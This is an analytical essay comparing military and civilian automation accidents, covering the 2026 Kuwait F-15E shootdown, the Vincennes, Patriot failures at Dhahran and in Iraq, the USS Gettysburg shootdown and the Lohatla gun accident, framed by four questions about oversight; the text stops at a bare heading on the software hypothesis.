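# Automation accidents in military and civilian high-consequence systems: how the two records compare

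## What is compared, and what it means for oversight to catch an error

Armed forces and civilian industries both use automated systems for dangerous work, and both have had accidents with them. The best-known military cases are air-defence systems that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft, and early-warning computers that falsely reported nuclear attacks. The civilian ones include two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the "flash crash" of the US stock market in 2010. Most of these accidents involved high-consequence systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill many people, start a war or disrupt a market within minutes.

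A handful of such cases is not enough to conclude that one sector supervises its automation better than the other. Civil aviation has independent investigators who publish their findings, and armed forces have drill, discipline and long experience with machines that kill. Either fact could be used to argue that one sector is better, but neither settles the question because "supervises better" can mean several different things.

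### What counts as an automation accident

An automation accident is unintended harm, or a near-miss, that would not have happened but for how an automated function behaved or how people relied on it. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Automation need not be the only cause, or the one that deserves the blame.

Official inquiries often use a narrower definition of failure. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in US military accidents, notes that people usually define a software failure as code that does not meet its performance requirements. By that standard, the software of the destroyer USS John McCain did not fail in August 2017, when the ship hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software, and the Navy's review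 conceded that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. If the software helped cause the collision, as Ding argues, the wider definition counts this as a failure even though the code ran as written.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses a similarly broad idea of failure, in which an autonomous system has failed whenever it no longer behaves as its human operator intends, whether because of a malfunction, a software bug, hacking, a change in the environment or human error. This idea does not include someone who trusts a working display too much, so the definition above also covers reliance.

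### A hard case: the Kuwait shootdown of March 2026

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighter-bombers went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. This was fratricide, the military term for firing on one's own or allied forces, but it is much less clear whether it was an automation accident.

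Press reports soon pointed to fighter aircraft, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery with a computer classifying targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, unnamed people familiar with the episode said they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed the Journal's account and found it consistent with the damage to one of the jets, but could not confirm it. More than three months after the event, Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still called the single-fighter version uncorroborated.

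Even if a person fired, automation could still have played a part, because fighter pilots depend on automated functions to tell friend from foe. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that, beyond visual range, a pilot normally starts with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which queries the other aircraft's transponder, a radio device that answers with a friendly code. If no friendly answer comes back, the pilot moves on to visual identification. The former pilot added that a silent transponder does not justify firing unless the aircraft shows hostile intent. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (The Daily Beast, 2026) cites a source of the Journal's, who said only that the Kuwaitis, tense after the Iranian attacks, picked up the approaching American jets on radar and fired.

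Several hypothetical chains of events would fit these facts. The shootdown would be an automation accident if the Kuwaiti pilot sent the query, a fault blocked the reply, and the pilot took the silence as proof that the jets were hostile. It would also be one if a ground network wrongly labelled the jets hostile and passed the label to the fighter. If the pilot skipped the query, or looked at the jets and misjudged what they were, it would be a human misidentification, a kind of error that long predates computers. No public evidence shows that automation misled anyone, so for now the case does not belong in a count of automation accidents.

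An investigation could change that. On 24 September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the inquiry was still open and that public information did not fully explain the misidentification. The 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire, citing CENTCOM, but gives no cause. No investigation report appears to have become public by early December 2026. The delay is not in itself suspicious, since Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, described a "recently published" command investigation about a year after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024.

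### Four questions about oversight

Oversight here means everyone and everything charged with catching errors: designers' reviews, testers, certifiers, operators, automatic safeguards, investigators and regulators. They work at different moments and with different information, so one overall grade would hide most of what matters. Four questions separate their work:

1. Did anyone stop the fault before the system entered use?
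2. Did anyone, or any safeguard, stop it during the event?
3. Did the investigation find the cause?
4. Did a correction prevent a repeat?

Designers, testers and certifiers are responsible for stopping faults before a system is used. Certifiers formally determine whether the system is safe enough to use. All three groups have time and are not working in an emergency, but they can examine only the conditions they think of. Scharre points out that a complex system has too many possible interactions, both internal and with its surroundings, for anyone to verify them all.

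Operators and automatic safeguards respond to real conditions but have very little time. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do before a human can correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is in its setting and how long a failure continues before someone corrects it. That time depends on the form of control. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system continues unless a human intervenes, and slow communications or the time needed to recognize a problem may delay the intervention. With a fully autonomous system, people learn what happened afterwards. A capable crew may therefore fail to stop an accident because the designers left it only a few seconds to act.

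The McCain inquiries showed that finding the cause of an accident takes evidence, access and a willingness to look beyond the last person who touched the controls. Investigators may not have the money and authority needed to prevent a repeat. Even a known fault may go unrepaired. In February 1991, a Patriot missile-defence system failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding recounts that technical specialists already knew of the timing error responsible and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without a restart.

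A sector can therefore do well on one question and badly on another. In 1979, false data reached live American missile-warning computers, so the checks before use failed, but nobody launched a missile. Civil aviation has a strong tradition of accident investigation, but the second 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first.

### Two theories of why accidents happen

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a pessimistic account of how much to expect from oversight. Normal accident theory, as Ding summarises it, starts from two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, many events happen at once and interact, so managers and operators struggle to identify a fix even for a trivial problem. In a tightly coupled system, small mishaps escalate quickly into disasters. Tight coupling calls for central authority, but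 complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand how the system works. An organization cannot fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents are unavoidable. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, though they may still be rare.

The 1979 alert is a standard example. In Ding's account, data from a training tape entered the system just as a ground station circuit briefly failed, a coincidence hardly anyone could have predicted.

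High reliability theory grew out of studies of organizations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents, including the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. Its proponents credit training, redundancy (backup people and equipment), dedication to learning from failures, and deference to whoever has the most expertise. In reply to Perrow's dilemma, they say these organizations move authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires, and let experienced operators bypass some procedures. Perrow's side answers that every backup makes the system more complex by adding parts and interactions.

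The two theories lead us to expect different results. If Perrow is right, it hardly matters whether a system is military or civilian. A missile-warning network and an electronic stock market are both complex and tightly coupled, so both will have accidents no matter who supervises them. We would expect investigators to find mostly unusual combinations of small faults, and some repairs to cause new problems. The most useful oversight would be whatever gives people more time to respond during an accident.

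If the high reliability theorists are right, accident records should depend more on the organization than on the sector, and a well-trained command should do better than a poorly trained one in the same service. The Gettysburg shootdown fits this prediction, since the investigation that Seck describes found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The case is still awkward for the theory because the jet was preparing to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, and the carrier community supplied the theory's model cases. The theory is also hard to disprove, because after any accident one can say that the organization was not highly reliable. Normal accident theory is hard to disprove too, because no accident-free period, however long, contradicts its prediction that an accident will come eventually.

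Ding uses the Dhahran failure as evidence against both schools. He argues that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense because its cause was well understood and a fix existed, which is hard to dispute. He also argues that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented it, because the fault lay in the distance between Army users and the contractor's programmers. His own explanation begins with how armed forces buy software. The claim about culture is less convincing, because an organization devoted to learning from failures would presumably have hurried a known patch to the front, or at least told crews to restart the computer.

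### The cases and their limits

The table lists the main cases. The Kuwait shootdown is in it as an open case.

| Date | System | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | | |
| November 1979 | US missile-warning computers | None (false warning of nuclear attack) |
| June 1980 | US missile-warning computers | None (false warning of nuclear attack) |
| September 1983 | Soviet early-warning satellites | None (false warning of nuclear attack) |
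| July 1988 | Air-defence system of the cruiser USS Vincennes | 290 deaths on an Iranian airliner |
| February 1991 | Patriot missile defence, Dhahran | 28 deaths |
| March–April 2003 | Patriot missile defence, Iraq war | 3 deaths in two allied aircraft |
| October 2007 | Anti-aircraft gun, Lohatla, South Africa | 9 deaths |
| August 2017 | Navigation software of the destroyer USS John McCain | 10 deaths |
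| December 2024 | Air defence of the cruiser USS Gettysburg | One US Navy fighter lost |
| March 2026 | Kuwaiti air defences; role of automation unknown | Three US fighter-bombers lost |
| **Civilian** | | |
| May 2010 | Automated trading on US stock markets | Sudden fall in share prices, mostly reversed the same day |
| August 2012 | Order software of the trading firm Knight Capital | Loss of well over 400 million dollars |
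| March 2018 | Uber's driverless test car, Tempe, Arizona | 1 death |
| October 2018 and March 2019 | Flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths in two crashes |

These cases are famous because something went wrong, which limits what they can show. A fault that a tester finds and removes causes no accident and rarely enters the public record. In almost any list of accidents, military or civilian, nobody will have stopped the fault before use. Whether someone stopped it during the event is nearly as predictable, because someone did in the near-misses and nobody did in time in the rest. The cases can show how a fault got past the testers and the crew, and who had noticed it earlier, but not how often testers and crews succeed. Measuring that would take accident rates, adjusted for exposure (the amount of use in which an accident could have happened) and disclosure (the share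 of accidents, and of what is known about them, that becomes public). The cases themselves can differ freely between the two sectors only in whether people found the causes and prevented repeats.

Which cases become famous also depends on disclosure. Leaving Kuwait aside, seven of the nine military cases are American. This is weak evidence that American forces have more such accidents than others, since the United States has published investigations into many of its own accidents and other states may publish nothing. Even American disclosure can be slow and partial. On 2 December 2026 the Associated Press obtained the US Army's review of an Iranian drone strike that had killed six soldiers in Kuwait nine months earlier. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the review runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them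 blank. All four civilian cases involve US companies or markets. The comparison is therefore largely between two American systems of oversight, and it may not hold for Russia or China.

Combat further complicates the comparison, because an enemy may cause confusion on purpose and because holding fire can also get people killed. In June 2026 Iranian pilots said on state television that they had attacked a US base in Kuwait at an altitude below 50 feet and in radio silence, and that the confusion after their raid led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15Es. Binnie reports this as their claim, and they had a strong motive to make it. The danger of holding fire is better documented. The drone that killed the six soldiers struck less than a day before the F-15Es went down; radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded. An air-defence crew in that position can get friendly forces killed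 either by firing or by waiting, whereas a trading firm can switch off its software and an airline can ground its fleet, losing only money. A wrong shot in combat is therefore weaker evidence of poor oversight than a similar error in peacetime. The military cases that compare most fairly with the civilian ones are those in which no enemy was attacking: the three false nuclear warnings, the gun at Lohatla, which fired during an exercise, and the McCain collision.

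## Air-defence systems that failed or fired on the wrong aircraft: Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg

The four events below involve two American systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects radar, computers, displays and missiles, and can automate the whole sequence from tracking a target to firing at it. Patriot does similar work for the US Army on land. Aboard the Vincennes in 1988, in Iraq in 2003 and aboard the Gettysburg in 2024, crews and computers misidentified civilian or friendly aircraft as attackers. At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile.

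### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iranian airliners and fighters both used the airfield, and the flight's route led towards the ship. Seven minutes and five seconds after the Vincennes first detected the aircraft, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His findings and his superiors' comments make up the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report.

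American directives in the Gulf required ships to mark every track coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, so the Airbus was marked that way from the start. A sailor then queried it with the ship's friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment and read a military code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The Airbus was not sending that code. The equipment accepted replies only from a set range of distances, which the operator had to move by hand to follow an aircraft. He had set it over Bandar Abbas, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label, and it remained in place.

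Aegis accurately tracked the Airbus climbing steadily. But about 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the sailor coordinating tactical information began to call out that it was descending. Three others on watch believed the same. The officer Rogers relied on for the air picture had the correct altitude on his console, but he passed the report on without looking and later testified that he had no reason to doubt it. Rogers was following the gunboats on one of the large shared screens, which could not show a contact's altitude in real time.

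Nobody has settled why sailors with accurate data reported the opposite. Fogarty's inquiry leaned towards "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure that an attack is under way unconsciously reject whatever does not fit. A later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, described in Ding's *Machine Failing*, starts with a change of track number. The Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had it as 4131. The computers matched the two tracks to one aircraft, kept 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Rogers then asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was true of the Navy jet, not the airliner.

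That account has some support, because the same history puts the airliner's speed at 360 knots, which means both halves of the answer were wrong for Flight 655. But it is a reconstruction, and Ding presents it only as possible. He also mentions a simpler explanation, that sailors misread the decreasing distance to the aircraft as decreasing altitude.

Either of these mistakes would be easier to make on a poor display. Aegis gave no warning when it reassigned a track number, and it had no indicator for rate of altitude change. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare altitude readings taken at different moments, in his head or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, recalls in *Machine Failing* that he fought for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. His account needs some caution, because he is recalling an argument that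 later events seemed to vindicate. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reached much the same view in 1988. In his comments on the Fogarty report, he recommended that the Navy look at showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably changed nothing. He thought the F-14 label had not mattered much either, because even without it, an aircraft assumed to be hostile would still have been approaching a ship in battle. If Crowe was right on both points, the shootdown would have happened even without the errors in reading the equipment, and it would hardly count as an automation accident. Crist's view fits Rogers's conduct better. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles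 but held back, partly because the contact gave off none of the electronic emissions he expected from a fighter. He gave the order to fire at about nine miles, just after hearing that the aircraft was diving at him.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, saw a gradual climb and no fighter emissions, and correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. The second ship should have been a safeguard, but the reputation of the more advanced system kept Carlson from speaking up.

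Fogarty's inquiry was quick and in some respects frank. Within weeks it overturned what Crowe had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two versions. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, but Fogarty established that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. The official position on responsibility was much softer. Crowe laid the main blame on Iran and found no culpable conduct aboard the ship, and the U.S. Department of Defense withdrew a letter of censure that Central Command had given one officer.

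The inquiry did not extend to the designers of the displays. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the published report and none to RCA. Crowe wrote, correctly, that Aegis had performed as designed, but that did not show whether the design suited a crew under fire. The Navy's tests had not shown this either. Three weeks after the shootdown, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that crews in Aegis trials could deduce the general direction, timing and type of upcoming attacks. Its staff had done their interviews before July 1988, so hindsight did not affect the finding.

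### Patriot at Dhahran, February 1991

The GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the cause of the Dhahran failure. When a Patriot radar detects a fast object, the software predicts where the object will be at the next look and opens a "range gate", a window of distance around that point. If an echo appears inside the window, the system keeps tracking the object; otherwise, it drops the object as a false detection.

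The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the computer started, and the software multiplied that count by 0.1 to get seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. The computer stored the number in 24 bits and cut off the rest, so its "0.1" was too small by about 0.000000095. The resulting timing error was harmless at first but grew with every tick, and after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it reached about 0.34 seconds. A Scud moving at roughly 2,000 metres a second, the speed the GAO's figures imply, covers almost 700 metres in that time.

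| Hours since last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.027 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.165 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.247 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.343 | 687 |

The GAO calculated that after about 20 hours of continuous running, the window would have moved so far that the target fell outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours on 25 February. Its radar detected the Scud, but the software searched for it in the wrong place, and the battery did not launch. The designers had expected crews to move a Patriot often and run it for only a few hours at each site, so clock drift over several days had not seemed dangerous.

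On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Programmers finished a correction by 16 February. On 21 February the Patriot project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the missile killed 28 soldiers.

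These dates qualify the usual complaint that the Army gave the patch a low priority. The correction was finished five days after the Israeli data arrived, which was quick, and some delay in delivery was to be expected in wartime. The advice to crews is harder to excuse. Restarting the computer took about a minute and reset the clock error to zero, so a message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have protected the barracks without new software.

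### Patriot in Iraq, March and April 2003

In the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence task, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and that none did any damage, and it judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries were also involved in three friendly-fire incidents.

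On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Tornado was descending towards its base on a path that met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they had to cover many types of missile found around the world, whether or not Iraq had them. The battery's crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The board thought that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and it also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the simpler IFF modes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had no direct link to headquarters.

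The crew had about one minute to decide, according to an inquiry passage quoted in *Machine Failing*, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. Their training had covered generic threats and given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The failure therefore involved both the software's label and the crew's lack of an independent means of checking it.

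Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and destroyed it, without hurting anyone. Ding reports that Patriot radars had locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots already feared flying near them. In this case the Patriot did not fire, and the damage came from the pilot's reasonable response to its faulty behaviour.

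About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and for a different reason. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce the track of a nonexistent missile, which operators called a ghost track. Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to foresee this interaction, and it fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident better than anything else in the 2003 record. The Tornado case fits much less well, because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody had corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

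The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes, but it named three shortfalls. First, Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF then in use, had performed very poorly. Second, crews lacked a shared picture of the sky. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft exchanged far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. Third, Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a different war. The system worked largely automatically and the Army had trained its operators to trust it, which made sense for a mass missile attack.

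In Iraq, there were nine engagements of ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition sorties. Suppose, for illustration, that the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. There would have been 41 false missiles and nine real ones, and a crew that trusted the missile label would have been wrong about four times in five. The real rate was evidently far lower, but the example shows why a classifier that works well under heavy attack can, with no change to its code, mislead its crew when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

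Poor IFF performance did not surprise the Defense Science Board, which noted that many training exercises had already revealed it. The panel said it was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The exercises, a form of oversight before use, had exposed the fault, but the people who saw the results could not, or did not, get it repaired.

The panel asked for a repaired IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control over what a battery does, with new software, displays and training to support it. It expected better connections between systems to come mainly from MEADS, a successor due to replace Patriot by about 2015, which the United States in the end did not buy. The changes the Army is known to have made were more modest. According to *Machine Failing*, the military upgraded Patriot's software and adjusted the displays to help operators,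 but did not change how it buys and develops such systems. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, later studied how crews had come to trust the automation so much. The F/A-18 pilot died about ten days after the Tornado's crew, before any of this happened.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, the Navy shot down one of its own jets. Early on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea (just before midnight GMT on the 21st), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first hit its target a moment after the two crew members ejected, and the second missed. The Navy's command investigation, released in December 2025, is detailed enough to separate the equipment's behaviour, the crew's preparation and the captain's decisions.

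The equipment had been failing for weeks. Seck reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was out for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who described stale IFF data on the screens, and replies that the system failed to match with its other tracking data. At the critical time, the early-warning aircraft's radar was also malfunctioning, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land. As a result, the returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown".

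The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but a few paragraphs later lists the malfunctioning IFF among the causes. The two statements agree only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software. The Navy's own press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is more misleading because it leaves out the equipment altogether. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, so anyone who read only the release would take this for a purely human error. Yet a Navy officer who briefed reporters on the investigation said that the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not just on the Gettysburg.

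The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The Aviationist reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and many in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat, did not know when or how the aircraft would return. The Houthi forces in Yemen answered the strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

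A new watch took over while the jets were on their way back. Its members did not know that the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they mistook the unknown contacts for anti-ship cruise missiles. Their ignorance of the fault was probably the most important link in the chain of events. A one-sentence warning from the outgoing watch, which required no new software, would have given them a reason to read very little into "unknown".

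The investigators accepted that Hodges had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him understand it better, but they concluded that the information available to him, taken as a whole, should have stopped him from firing. They also wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

The second jet was nearly lost too, and the people and procedures meant to stop the engagement played no part in saving it. Its crew had watched the first missile explode when they saw another turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and prepared to eject, but waited a moment longer because the missile's motor seemed to be burning out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, and fell into the sea. The crew of the Gettysburg also targeted a third Super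 Hornet but did not fire. By then somebody had radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but Seck recounts that the watch captain on the carrier group's staff gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than 55 million dollars correcting Aegis faults and has started 15 training initiatives. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this is enough, because the Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, Taylor (2026) quotes the admiral responsible for the Navy's combat systems saying that software improvements now reach deployed ships much faster. His main example was defence against drones, so the remark does not show that every ship has a working IFF.

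### The four questions

| Event | Stopped before use? | Stopped during the event? | Cause found? | Repeat prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No. Tests did not surprise the crews | No. The captain of the Sides suspected an airliner but kept silent | Partly. The inquiry showed that Aegis had the right data; the source of the "descending" report is disputed | Unclear. Crist ordered a change to the rule on tracks from Iran, and Crowe recommended new displays |
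| Dhahran, 1991 | No | No. A restart would have cleared the error | Yes, to a fraction of a second | Yes for this fault, one day late |
| Iraq, 2003 | No. Tests and exercises had revealed faults | No | Largely, though data were missing | Not during the war; software and displays changed later |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | No. The IFF fault was fleet-wide | No for the first jet; the second escaped when the missile missed | Largely, though the Navy withheld many conclusions | Too early to tell |

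The first column looks worse than the cases justify. In most of these events, somebody had noticed the weakness in time. Israeli soldiers measured Patriot's drift, exercises exposed problems with Mode IV, and sailors on the Gettysburg had lived with a faulty IFF for weeks. Jaffe's objection to the Aegis display would be another example if his memory is accurate. But noticing the weakness did not lead to a repair in time, or even to a warning for the people on watch. Like any list of famous accidents, though, this one omits the warnings that engineers acted on.

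Answers in the last column depend on what counts as a repeat. Dhahran is a clear success if only the same fault in the same system counts, but under a wide enough definition every shootdown repeats the one before. A fairer test is whether a later accident involved something that an earlier inquiry had told the services to fix. In 2005 the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to repair its IFF and give its air-defence crews a common picture of the sky. By 2024 the Navy had moved to a newer form of IFF, Mode 5, and the Gettysburg's sailors reported, among other faults, that their screens did not always display it.

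## The 2007 anti-aircraft gun accident at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise on a training range. Unlike in the shootdowns above, there was no enemy to confuse anyone. Writers still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing people. The army's board of inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part, and if the board was right, this may not have been an automation accident.

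### The line of guns

Mosiuoa Lekota, South Africa's defence minister, gave the first full official account to Parliament four days after the deaths (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). An air-defence regiment had come to the army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, for an annual exercise. On the morning of the accident, one of its batteries lined up eight guns, 20 metres apart and all facing the same way, to fire at ground targets up to two kilometres away. It was the battery's first firing with live ammunition. The guns were Mark Vs, twin-barrelled 35 mm weapons made by the Swiss company Oerlikon, each with a crew of four.

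A Mark V has two firing modes. In electric mode, the barrels move freely within safety boundaries that a computer enforces. In manual mode, the crew aims at the target and then clamps the barrels so they cannot move sideways. Lekota said all eight guns were in manual mode.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the line had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, until it pointed along the line, and one barrel fired a short burst. The shells hit the nearest gun and killed or injured soldiers at the guns beyond it. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

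Accounts disagree on how long the burst lasted and how many shells were fired, but in all of them it was too short for anyone to intervene. The text of Lekota's speech gives 15 to 20 shots "in under a second". *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007), a report of the same speech, gives one-eighth of a second, a figure many later accounts repeat. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or roughly nine a second, so an eighth of a second is long enough for one or two shells, and 15 to 20 would take about two seconds. The eighth-of-a-second figure cannot be right if the shell count is even roughly correct.

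### What the board found

The police opened an investigation with forensic experts, and the armed forces set up a board of inquiry under Johan Jooste, a retired major general. According to Mail & Guardian's *Investigation into military accident under way* (2007), the board had to establish the cause, consider criminal and civil liability, and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. Lekota promised that Jooste was not "beholden" to anybody. But Jooste was a former officer leading the armed forces' inquiry into their own gun, technicians and safety drill.

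Independent engineers and scientists headed the board's technical committee. In *Accident investigation*, a poster for a conference of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, Kirsten (2008) explains that the committee had to investigate a failure that a separate "failure review board" had already identified. This is a sensible way to find out why a part broke, but a less reliable way to check for other problems. It is not publicly known what the review board had ruled out before the committee started.

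Lekota announced the results on 25 January 2008. The failure was in gun 124, at the connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono, 2008). A small spring pin apparently gave way. The army had 48 of these guns, in service since 1991, and the board reported sheared pins in ten of them.

The minister's summary did not explain how a broken connection made the gun swing. The motor may have stayed connected to the gearbox while the lever was set to "hand", and so turned the gun. Or the break may have left the mounting free to turn and recoil pushed it round, since a single barrel firing to one side of the centre line twists the mounting. Both explanations are guesses based on the description of the part.

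The pin is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. At least nine other guns had the same broken pin, and there is no public report of a similar accident with any of them. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise without trouble, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns. If the ten pins had already broken by then and the army picked those eight guns at random, the chance that at least one of them had a broken pin was about 87 per cent. Something else probably had to go wrong too, and the obvious candidates are the repair and the clamp. The clamp should have held the barrels whatever happened to the selector lever. It may have failed, the technicians may not have refastened it, or it may have depended on the part that broke.

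### The dispute with the manufacturer

The technical committee found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about this failure or explained how to correct the fault or prevent it through maintenance. He would not name the company, though press reports had been naming Oerlikon since the day after the accident. He did not know whether the earlier failure had killed anyone, or whether the manufacturer accepted responsibility for the deaths at Lohatla.

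The accusation is one side of a dispute. No reply from Oerlikon appears to have become public, and the published findings do not show when or how the company learned of the foreign failure. The army also has to explain why sheared pins in a fifth of its guns had gone unnoticed, or at least unrepaired, before nine people died. Missing maintenance instructions would partly explain that.

### The software hypothesis

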